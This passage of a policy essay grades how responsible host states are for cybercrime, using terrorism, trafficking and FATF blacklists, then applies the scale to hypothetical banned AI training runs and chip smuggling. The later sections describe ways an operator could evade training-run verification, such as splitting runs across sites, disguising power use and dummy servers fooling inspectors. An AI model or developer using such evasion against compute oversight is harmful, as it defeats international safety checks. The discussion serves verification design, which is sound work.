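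A series of requests is also more informative than a single one. Suppose an American official sends the same host state two files of equal quality, one about an obscure gang and one about a gang with suspected contacts in the intelligence service. If the police act on neither, they may be incapable. If they act only on the first, the official has good evidence that the second gang is protected, though she still won't know whether it takes orders or pays bribes.

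## Whether grading and penalties change governments' conduct

A government that concludes another state is protecting a gang can keep that judgement private, or it can publish a grade and attach penalties to it. An official list of offending states has only been proposed for hacking, but similar lists for terrorism, human trafficking and money laundering have existed for decades. Those lists offer the best available evidence of how a bad grade affects a government.

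### How a country gets onto a list

Since 1979 the US secretary of state has been able to designate countries whose governments have "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". A designated country loses American aid and arms sales, faces controls on goods with military uses, and can expect the US to oppose its requests for World Bank loans. Every country on the list gets the same label, as Byman complained. To remove a country, the president must tell Congress either that its leaders and policies have fundamentally changed, or that it has supported no terrorism for six months and has promised not to support it in future.

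The State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report, which began in 2001, has more grades, which measure a government's efforts against trafficking, not how much trafficking there is. Tier 1 governments meet the minimum standards in American law. Tier 2 governments don't meet them but are making significant efforts to, and Tier 3 governments do neither. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. A government with a bad grade can lose American aid, but Kelley and Simmons write in *Politics by Number* (2015) that this has rarely happened, because of waivers and because some of the countries were already under sanctions.

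Since 2020 the report has also named governments with a "policy or pattern" of trafficking, such as those that force their own citizens to work on state projects. This finding, which left the tiers unchanged, distinguishes a government that neglects to catch traffickers from one that traffics people itself. The tiers alone could not make that distinction, which is roughly the difference between level 3 and level 9 on Healey's scale.

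The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its reviewers examine each country about once a decade, and its members then decide whether to list it. Countries on the grey list have serious gaps in their controls but, as *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) explains, have promised to close them by agreed deadlines. The black list is for the worst cases. FATF has called for countermeasures, such as restrictions on financial transactions, only against Iran and North Korea. It can't fine anyone, so any harm to a listed country has to come from banks and other governments.

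### New laws after a bad grade

Kelley and Simmons tested whether the trafficking report leads countries to make trafficking a crime. They recorded when each of up to 160 countries passed a full law between 2000 and 2011. A full law covered sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children and set minimum sentences of three to five years. During that period, 107 countries passed one. The table shows how likely a country without such a law was to pass one in a given year, compared with countries that were not in the report.

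| Grade | Likelihood of passing a full law |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times as high |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times as high (weak evidence of any difference) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times as high |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times as high |

If a country outside the report had a 2 per cent chance of passing the law in a given year, these ratios would imply a chance of about 9 per cent on the watch list and 14 or 15 per cent in Tier 3. A country's first fall to the watch list or below also roughly doubled its chance of passing the law in the third year afterwards.

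Countries outside the report are a poor comparison group, though. In the early years, the State Department left out countries if it had too little information or knew of fewer than about 100 cases, and a government with few known victims has less reason to legislate. Comparing the watch list with Tier 2 is fairer, since both groups are in the report. By that comparison, the watch list makes a new law about 2.7 times as likely, which is still a large difference.

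Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department gave bad grades to countries that were about to legislate anyway. The countries with bad grades tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made them slower to act. The main results also held when the European Union's members were excluded, and when the countries that stayed in Tier 1 or Tier 3 throughout were excluded.

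Embarrassment seems to have mattered more than money. American aid had little effect by itself, and countries that passed the law received no extra aid afterwards. When Pakistan rose from the watch list, its Interior Ministry credited the minister in a press release and said the change had improved the country's "stature".

### Banks and the financial lists

The argument for FATF's lists relies more on financial pressure. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that the listings significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. In a talk at UCLA, Morse said that banks use the list to judge risk, so firms and individuals in a listed country face delayed payments and higher costs, and their complaints become a political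 problem for the government.

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) questioned the first step, that listing harms a country financially. In Morse's data, listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks. But gaps in the economic statistics had reduced the sample to ten of the 47 countries that FATF listed in the period. When all 47 are included, along with 88 countries that FATF never listed, the estimated fall is only 2.3 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Foreign direct investment, World Bank aid and portfolio inflows don't show clear harm either. A likely reason is that banks can consult dozens of other lists and buy detailed reports on individual clients, so a warning about a whole country adds little to what they know.

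The dispute isn't quite over, because payment records show that newly grey-listed countries receive up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. Such a drop could hurt small firms and families without affecting total lending much.

Fear of the financial harm from greylisting can change policy even if the harm is mostly imaginary. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* reports that businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of listing to press governments for reform, and that governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. A finance minister who already wants a law has good reason to exaggerate what a listing would cost. But the threat works only while people believe it, and a government that stays on the grey list for years without losing investors may stop worrying.

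### Laws on paper and laws in use

These studies mostly measure legislation, and a government can pass a law without enforcing it. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's instruction to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires. Kelley and Simmons studied new laws because these are relatively easy to observe, and they accept that enforcing a law is harder than passing one.

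Pakistan's time on FATF's grey list, from June 2018 to October 2022, is one of the better examples of changed enforcement. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. In 2022 another court convicted Sajid Mir, whom the United States accuses of helping to plan the 2008 attacks on Mumbai. Pakistani officials had earlier said Mir was dead. Mir's conviction is strong evidence that Pakistan had been unwilling rather than unable to arrest him. It is weaker evidence of a lasting change, because the charges concerned financing rather than the attacks, and FATF was about to decide whether to take Pakistan off the list.

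A public grade would probably do more to get cybercrime laws passed than to get them enforced. The trafficking study gives some reason to expect that a country at level 2 because it has no law against hacking might well pass one to escape a bad grade. Russia already has such laws and has used them, as the REvil arrests showed. A government at level 3 or above would have to arrest people it has chosen to protect, and there is much less evidence that a grade can make it do that.

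### Penalties on Russian proxies

Hakmeh and colleagues reviewed what Ukraine and its allies have done to Russia's hackers since 2022. They think the most successful measure was Operation Cronos in February 2024, in which police from more than ten countries seized the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit, exposed its internal data and charged some of its associates. The gang soon had a website again, but its partners no longer trusted it and its activity fell sharply.

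*Ending the Ransomware Scourge Requires Punishing Its Enablers* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, suggests that LockBit was not finished so quickly. It cites an industry count in which LockBit was the second most active ransomware group of 2024. That count includes the weeks before the police operation, so it doesn't show that the gang recovered.

Arrests abroad also seem to have some effect. South Korea and Italy handed over Russians linked to the Phobos ransomware, and another country extradited Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian. American prosecutors accuse her of working with two pro-Russian groups, and she has pleaded not guilty. Hakmeh and colleagues think such cases plausibly frighten casual participants, who may want to travel. European police also sent warnings to volunteers in one of those groups, NoName057(16), and believe some of them gave up, though nobody has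 verified how many.

Sanctions and expulsions look weaker. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned 18 GRU officers and three of the agency's units, but such officers often have few Western assets to freeze. The European Union has underused the system of graduated responses to cyberattacks it has had since 2017, partly because its members struggle to agree. European countries have expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats since the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly without tying the expulsions to particular cyberattacks, which a government should do if it wants to deter them.

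Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that there is "no publicly available evidence" that these measures have changed Russia's strategic reliance on proxies. Russia might have used proxies even more without the penalties, but outsiders can't tell. However, the most effective measures hindered the hackers' work and required nothing from the Russian government, so their success isn't evidence that pressure can move a host state to a lower level of responsibility.

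FDD concludes that Washington should punish the host state itself, and proposes a formal list of "state sponsors of cybercrime", modelled on the terrorism list, with Russia as the obvious first entry. But a new label would probably have less effect on Russia than on any other country, because Russia is already under heavy sanctions. FDD itself notes that Zservers, a Russian hosting company sanctioned in 2025, probably had few if any links to American banks. A list might have more effect on a country that still has Western trade and investment to lose.

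Hakmeh and colleagues suggest something similar, but with graduated consequences, and with help instead of penalties for countries that lack the means to act. Their version seems better because a single category would repeat the terrorism list's main fault.

### Executive Order 14390

The United States has since adopted much of the threat but not the list. On 6 March 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*, which says that foreign regimes often give "willing or tacit state support" to cybercrime. It tells the secretary of state to demand that governments act against criminal groups on their territory, and to ensure that nations that "tolerate" the crimes face consequences, such as cuts in aid, targeted sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties and the expulsion of complicit officials and diplomats.

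Toleration is level 3, so governments can face penalties under the order even if they have given no active help. The order doesn't specify who will decide that a government tolerates cybercrime, what evidence that requires, or how a government could clear its name. It also makes no separate provision for a country that tries to stop cybercrime but fails. A secretary of state could add all of this, but a foreign minister can't tell from the order what her country must do to avoid the penalties. Governments graded in the trafficking report, by contrast, have written standards to follow and receive a new grade every year.

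The most visible penalty so far falls on individuals. On 23 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for people responsible for or complicit in cybercrime, which can extend to their immediate families, according to Reuters' *US announces visa restriction policy for people complicit in cybercrime* (2026). Punjabi Jagran's *ਅਮਰੀਕਾ ਦਾ ਸਖ਼ਤ ਫ਼ੈਸਲਾ* (2026) traces the policy to the March order. The Express Tribune's *US announces new visa restrictions targeting cybercrime, online scam networks* (2026) reports that the policy is based on a section of immigration law that lets the secretary exclude foreigners on foreign policy grounds. An official who protects a gang and has a daughter at an American university might care more about these restrictions than about a speech at the United Nations. In November the Treasury's financial crime unit also brought banks and police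 together to share information about scam centres' finances, according to Newsroom America.

The biggest step came in August, when the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) set up a programme in which vetted American companies may break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. A federal official must approve each operation in writing, and the government can require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million. The United States would be at level 7 under Healey's definitions for these operations, since it directs outsiders to carry them out. This is the tightly controlled delegation that Maurer recommended.

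The memorandum also tells officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This rule is in tension with the March order's statement that state support is common, but if officials had to rule out state involvement before every operation, the companies would seldom get permission to act. The rule also makes mistakes easy. A gang that takes half its targets from an intelligence service is not "wholly" under its direction, so a company could attack it as an ordinary criminal group and end up fighting the intelligence service.

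None of these measures penalises a government for tolerating cybercrime, although the order's most novel threat was to do so. The effect of such a penalty cannot be studied until the United States imposes one on a named country.

### Afghanistan in 2001

After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, the UN Security Council demanded in 1999 that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. It banned most flights by Taliban aircraft and froze Taliban funds, then added an arms embargo in December 2000, but the Taliban did not hand him over. Although this was one of the clearest modern cases of harbouring, Afghanistan was never on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, because Washington did not recognise the Taliban as the country's government.

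On the evening of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush said the United States would make no distinction between the terrorists and those who harboured them. He later demanded that the Taliban surrender al-Qaeda's leaders and close its camps. The Taliban asked for evidence against bin Laden, and American bombing began on 7 October. A week later, the Taliban offered to send him to a third country if the bombing stopped and they saw proof, but Bush refused to negotiate.

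There is no good evidence that the Taliban ordered the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission reported that their leader, Mullah Omar, had opposed attacking the United States that year. But the Taliban knew about the training camps, gave al-Qaeda protection and freedom of movement, and benefited from its money and fighters. That conduct is at least level 3 and arguably level 5. The United States went to war with the Taliban government without accusing it of directing the attacks, which is about as far as any state has gone in treating toleration like participation.

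The war had mixed effects on other governments' conduct. Pakistan agreed within days to help the United States, though Byman later judged that support for the Taliban was still its official policy. The Taliban lost power for almost twenty years and regained it in August 2021. Less than a year later, an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in central Kabul. American officials said senior Taliban figures had known he was there, but the Taliban denied it. If the Americans were right, even losing a war over harbouring al-Qaeda had not deterred all of the Taliban's leaders from doing so again.

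### Venezuela in 2025 and 2026

In March 2020 American prosecutors accused Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, of helping to lead the Cartel de los Soles, or Cartel of the Suns, which they described as a drug-trafficking organisation of senior officials. The name began as a nickname for corrupt generals, who wear suns on their uniforms. In July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned the cartel as a terrorist group headed by Maduro, and in November the State Department added it to a separate list of foreign terrorist organisations. If we extend Healey's scale from hacking to smuggling, a country whose president runs a trafficking group would be at level 9 or 10.

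The United States then used force. From September 2025 its military destroyed boats that it said were carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to stand trial.

In the indictment they unsealed that day, prosecutors used the cartel's name for a "patronage system" and a "culture of corruption" in which powerful officials profited by protecting traffickers, and no longer for an organisation that Maduro led. They still charged Maduro with conspiring to traffic cocaine. But a country whose officials sell protection could be anywhere from level 3 to level 5 for most shipments, and higher only for those its leaders helped to arrange.

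Prosecutors may have dropped a claim that they didn't need and would have struggled to prove to a jury, whereas the Treasury can impose sanctions on much less evidence. Even if so, the change is still worrying, because the government assigned the highest degree of responsibility where the standard of proof was lowest. It withdrew that claim after the bombing, and only when a court was about to test it.

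Trump had made a similar claim in March 2025 about Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan prison gang. He declared that it was acting partly at the direction of Maduro's government, and used this to deport alleged members under a wartime law. In April the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the views of American intelligence agencies, concluded that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. It did think that Venezuela's permissive environment helped the gang. FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they believed some Venezuelan officials had helped members to migrate. Trump's claim implied level 7, while most of his analysts supported something nearer level 3. In May the director of national intelligence dismissed the council's two leaders. Officials said the two had politicised intelligence, while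 critics said they were being punished for the assessment.

### Politics and the lists

A common complaint is that governments grade their enemies harshly and their friends kindly, and Venezuela is an extreme example. The terrorism list has plenty of others. The United States removed Iraq in 1982, when it wanted Iraq to hold out against Iran, and put it back in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A former Pentagon counterterrorism official later said that nobody had doubted Iraq's continuing involvement in terrorism when it came off the list. Sudan came off in 2020 after agreeing to pay $335 million to American victims and to normalise relations with Israel, though normalisation had nothing to do with whether Sudan supported terrorists.

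Trafficking grades have the same weakness. In 2015 the State Department raised Malaysia from Tier 3 to the watch list. The United States was then negotiating a trade agreement that included Malaysia, and Congress had just made such agreements harder to conclude with Tier 3 countries. Journalists reported that the department's trafficking specialists had lost 14 of 17 disputes with its diplomats over that year's grades.

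FATF's reviews are more technical, but according to Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, the only listed places in the Global North were Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. This may not reflect bias, since poorer countries often have weaker controls. However, Nershi reports that wealthy countries were among the worst performers in the customer-screening experiments, which makes the pattern harder to explain by the quality of controls alone. FATF also suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without putting it on either list, although Ukraine had asked FATF to list it.

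Defenders of the lists can reply that politics affects some entries without deciding most of them. In the trafficking report, American allies appear in every tier. Kelley and Simmons found that countries which traded more with the United States were no less likely to get a bad grade, and that those which received more American aid were more likely to get one. Bargaining over removal from a list can also be useful. Libya came off the terrorism list in 2006 after compensating the families of those killed in the Lockerbie bombing and giving up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and it might have conceded less without the hope of removal. Libya had also been under UN sanctions, though, so its concessions can't be attributed to the list alone.

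The reply is a fairly good defence of using lists to put pressure on governments, but a poor defence of using them as evidence, because a country that comes off a list after paying compensation may be treating militants as it did before. An analyst would do better to read the reasoning behind a grade. *Understanding the Adoption, Prioritization, and Biases Within Anti-Human Trafficking Policy*, a dissertation at Emory University, points out that the State Department publishes a written account of each country as well as a tier, and that political interests have more reason to influence the tier. When the account is harsh and the grade is lenient, the account is probably the better guide to what the government is doing.

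## Evidence on a government that hosts illicit AI training

As of December 2026, no international ban on AI training is in force, so no government has yet hosted a run that broke one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Their plan would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Any assessment of a host state's responsibility must therefore rely on what a training run physically needs and on present disputes that resemble a breach.

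### How a training run differs from a cyberattack

Victims of a cyberattack can report it and hand over their logs, but a training run may harm nobody until the model is finished and somebody uses it, so there may be no victim to report it before then. Most of the direct evidence is inside the host state, where foreign investigators can't go without permission.

A large training run leaves much more evidence than a cyberattack. Attack traffic can pass through a country in milliseconds without anyone there noticing. A large training run needs one or more buildings, thousands of specialised chips that most countries have to import, and a steady supply of electricity for weeks, so it leaves land records, customs declarations and power bills. Foreign chip makers and shipping companies hold copies of some of these records, so another government can check some of the evidence without the host state's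 help.

The length of a training run also gives other governments time to ask the host state to stop it and to see how the state responds. But the state has to act before the run ends, a deadline that most requests about hackers don't have. A finished model is a file that somebody can copy and take elsewhere, so police who arrive a day late may seize every chip without recovering the model.

### How large a run a government could miss

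A simple formula gives the length of a run:

*days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × 86,400)*

The table assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak in a 16-bit number format. It also assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The prices follow from an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

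| Size of run | H100 chips | Time | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 16 | 18 days | 22 kilowatts | $500,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts | $3.1 billion |

A government could easily miss the 10^24 run. Its thousand chips would fit into 125 ordinary eight-chip servers and use 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,200 American homes. The operator could put the servers in a warehouse and tell the electricity company it was a cold store.

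The 10^26 run, by contrast, uses about as much electricity as 120,000 homes, and a grid operator would normally have to plan for a new customer of that size. Customs officers would see billions of dollars' worth of chips arrive. In Corfu Channel, the judges inferred a state's knowledge from what an ordinary lookout would have noticed, and a 140-megawatt building would be at least as easy to notice. Still, a planning officer could know about the building without knowing what its computers were doing.

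These figures go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, running at half its peak speed in an 8-bit number format. An H100 running the same way would perform about 10^15 useful operations per second, so 400 of them could finish the 10^24-operation run in 29 days. B200s are about twice as fast, so 200 could finish it in the same time.

Better training methods matter even more over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, the requirement would fall 81-fold. Matching the model from today's 10^26 run would then take about 1,200 H100s for a month, few enough to hide in a warehouse. A model equivalent to today's 10^24 run would need only 12 H100s, which is below the 16-chip limit the MIRI plan sets for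 unmonitored sites. The run would also be far too small for the plan to prohibit. This is one reason the plan also restricts research on training methods.

An operator can also split a run between buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites could carry out the 10^26 run, and each would draw only 7 megawatts. If all twenty were in one country, the customs records would still add up to 100,000 chips. If they were spread evenly over ten countries, each government would see only two medium-sized data centres, and all ten might not know they were hosting part of a banned run.

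For now, the size of a training operation is useful evidence of what the host state knew. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly think that governments can probably see each other's leading AI projects fairly well as long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

### What each level would look like

Healey wrote his definitions for attacks, but they apply to illicit training with little change beyond replacing "the attack" with "the run". The table is an extrapolation from these definitions, since nobody has yet had a real case to test it on.

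| Level | What investigators might find | Innocent or lesser explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. The government would stop the run | A front company imported the chips under a false description. The operator lied about its use of power. Officials admit inspectors once they learn of the site, though at level 2 they may lack the law or the skills to close it. | A government may avoid learning what it would rather not know |
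| 3. Ignored | Customs and grid officials hold accurate records and nobody acts on them. A ministry renews permits after a warning and delays inspectors. Somebody may tip off the operator. | Slow courts; a bribed official; unrelated secrets at the site |
| 4. Encouraged | As at level 3, and officials praise the developer for defying the ban | Ordinary speeches about national leadership in AI |
| 5. Shaped | Officials who know about the run give it money, scarce electricity or customs waivers. Police keep inspectors away from the site. | Subsidies and protection that any data centre would get |
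| 6 and 7. Coordinated or ordered | Officials suggest or set the model's abilities or its deadline. A ministry has a contract for it, and the army tests early versions. | The army buys a finished model that it never asked for |
| 8. Rogue | A military or intelligence unit runs the project and hides it from the national leadership | Leaders who arranged not to be told |
| 9 and 10. Executed or integrated | State staff train the model on a state budget, alone or under joint command with a company | Lawful state research that shares the site |

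A dated warning that includes an address would show that the government knew about the run. To rule out level 2, investigators could also check how the same officials treat other people who use a lot of power in anonymous buildings, such as illegal cryptocurrency miners. If the electricity company finds and disconnects miners every month, the government can hardly claim that it cannot find a room with a thousand AI chips.

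Practical help separates level 5 from level 3, but only if the help is for the banned run. Suppose the energy minister learns what a data centre is training, and a week later, during a power shortage, the grid operator cuts off factories but spares that data centre. That would be good evidence of level 5. Warning the data centre's operator before an inspection would not be enough, since tip-offs also fit level 3.

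Subsidies are the most likely source of false accusations. Many governments offer data centres tax breaks, land or cheap electricity to attract investment, and a developer could accept these and then start a banned training run. The subsidies would have helped the run without anyone in government intending it. An investigator should find out whether other data centres got the same terms and, above all, whether the subsidies continued after the government learned about the run.

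Military use of the model is also ambiguous, because the degree of state responsibility depends heavily on when the military got involved. An army that regularly buys finished models it never asked for would be at level 4 or 5, like the Chinese bureaus that bought data i-Soon had already stolen. If officers were testing the model halfway through the training run, they knew about the run when they could still have stopped it, and they had probably asked for something.

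What missing records suggest depends on the size of the site. If a site with a thousand chips doesn't appear in the customs or planning files, the operator most likely deceived the state. Nobody can build a 140-megawatt site without dealing with officials, so if the civilian files don't mention one, somebody powerful probably kept it out of them. That would suggest level 5 or above, and perhaps a military project.

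### What inspectors could learn about the government's role

Research on verifying AI agreements is mostly about whether a breach has happened. Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a well-resourced state, which is sensible for designing inspections because a method that can catch a government should also catch a company. But their methods would therefore produce much the same evidence whether a government or a company was responsible.

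One of these methods is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator has to show that the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few for a banned run. On the assumptions used above, a 10^24 FLOP run needs about 700,000 H100-hours. A gap of that size in the register would be a serious warning, but inspectors could not tell from it whether the operator had hidden a run from the government or carried one out at the government's request.

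Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because very few companies make them. This could reveal more about the government, because inspectors who traced a batch of chips to an unregistered site could work back through the import papers. A forged certificate would suggest somebody had deceived the state. If the certificate was genuine and the official who signed it knew the stated purpose was false, the official was helping the operation.

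*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence.

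The technical methods, many of which don't exist yet, could eventually show precisely what the chips computed, but they would reveal almost nothing about who wanted it done. An engineer on the project might know more about that, for example that a colonel came to the weekly meetings. Baker and colleagues think that the methods that rely on people could be ready soonest, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A state can vet and threaten the staff of its own project, so their silence would be poor evidence that the state was not involved.

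A government's response to a whistleblower may be more informative than the whistleblower's report. If an employee tells the local police about a banned training run and the police raid the building, that is level 1 conduct. If the police instead arrest the employee for revealing secrets, the government knows about the run and is protecting it.

Baker and colleagues also note that an inspected party may refuse to cooperate. They suggest that others could then presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. This is a reasonable way to stop anyone from gaining by obstruction, but it doesn't establish the state's degree of responsibility. It also matters who refused, because a company that keeps inspectors out may be hiding from its own government, while a foreign ministry that denies them visas is acting for the state.

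A duty to report chips could make it easier to prove what the host state knew. Scher and colleagues include mandatory reporting among the ways to locate chips, along with searches by member countries' police and intelligence agencies. If governments themselves had to declare every site with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, they would have to explain any undeclared site. A government could believably say it didn't know about a thousand chips, but not about a hundred thousand, and an official who had signed a false declaration would have trouble calling it mere neglect. The duty would also let an honest government clear itself by reporting an illicit site before anyone else found it.

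Scher and colleagues treat covert state-backed projects inside member countries as a distinct threat to the agreement. They acknowledge that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work against such a project.

### Smuggled chips and the Senate testimony

The closest real case concerns American export controls, which bar companies from sending the most advanced AI chips to China without permission. China has never agreed to enforce these controls, so a grade here describes how involved the Chinese government is, not whether it has broken an obligation.

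On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought large numbers of the chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

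Huang's testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because admitting it was against his interest. It is not evidence about the Chinese government's role, and Huang said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the media. After the hearing, McGuire was still examining how the chips had reached China, and how many, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

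In March 2026 prosecutors alleged that a Southeast Asian company had acted as a front and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to 范 (2026), in *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈*. The accused allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to satisfy company stocktakers and American officials. On 8 December prosecutors added a third defendant and said that the group had diverted technology partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

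At the H100 price used above, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips. Training a single model, those chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in two days and a 10^26 FLOP run in about six months. The real servers may have held different chips and gone to many buyers, but smugglers who could move that much hardware in a few weeks could supply an illicit training run.

Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, has behaved much as a level 1 government would. In June 2025 its police joined American agents for an inspection at Megaspeed and an interview with its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Singapore is also investigating the company for fraud. Megaspeed says that inspections by American officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, according to China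 Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). If operators elsewhere did fool inspectors with dummy servers, a clean inspection is weak evidence that the chips are where they should be, though it can still be decent evidence that the host government is cooperating.

The Chinese government's level is harder to determine. In November the New York Times reported that the Ministry of State Security had set up a working group, under the minister, which helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) summarises the report. If it is accurate, China is at least at level 5, and at level 6 or 7 for any shipments that the ministry suggested or ordered. But the Times relied on current and former security officials from Asia, Europe and the United States, and outsiders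 can't check what they said. 范 points out that the Justice Department's published documents did not name the ministry.

The money in the case is an example of an ambiguous subsidy. About $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding reportedly passed through companies linked to Alice Huang's family or business associates, and some of it paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. According to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), the research did not establish that the Chinese military had used those data centres. China funds many technology projects, and the total doesn't show whether the officials who approved the grants knew where the chips would come from. China called the espionage allegations that accompanied these reports "pure fabrication".

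Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) relays a more confident view from CNN, that it is "incredibly hard" not to see a state-sponsored network. Megaspeed had grown in three years from an inactive gaming subsidiary into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. Growth like that requires rich backers, but Chinese technology companies want the chips enough to buy them without government encouragement.

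Purchases by state institutions are also hard to classify. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) used procurement records to show that universities under American restrictions had obtained the chips. Most Chinese universities belong to the state, so public employees were probably using restricted chips bought with public money. Level 9 probably does not fit, although a mechanical reading of the table would suggest it, because a professor who orders a server is not carrying out government policy, and an intelligence service is unlikely to leave its purchases in procurement records.

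On the public evidence, level 3 is a safe minimum for China. Its government has known about the allegations for a long time, and it could find large data centres full of foreign chips if it wanted to. Level 5 or above is plausible but depends on the anonymous officials' claims.

Weak enforcement alone would not justify even level 3. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a claim by insiders that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", the American department that administers chip export controls. A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments instead cites 17 defendants charged in six investigations. If the insiders are right, cases can stall even in the government that wrote the rules, so a stalled case in another country may also result from internal politics.

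Some Chinese developers may not need to smuggle chips. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Under a training ban, this would mean grading two governments. The government of the country with the data centre might be at level 1 because it did not know what foreign customers were training there, while the developer's own government might be at level 5 because it was paying for the run.

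### Models copied by mass querying

In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It is a normal research technique, but American AI companies forbid outsiders to use it on their models. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing it on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which got around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

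Most of the signs in the table are useless here, because querying a model doesn't require importing chips or building power lines. The evidence is in the American companies' logs, much as it would be after a cyberattack. These logs can link accounts to a developer, but they don't show whether any official knew about the querying.

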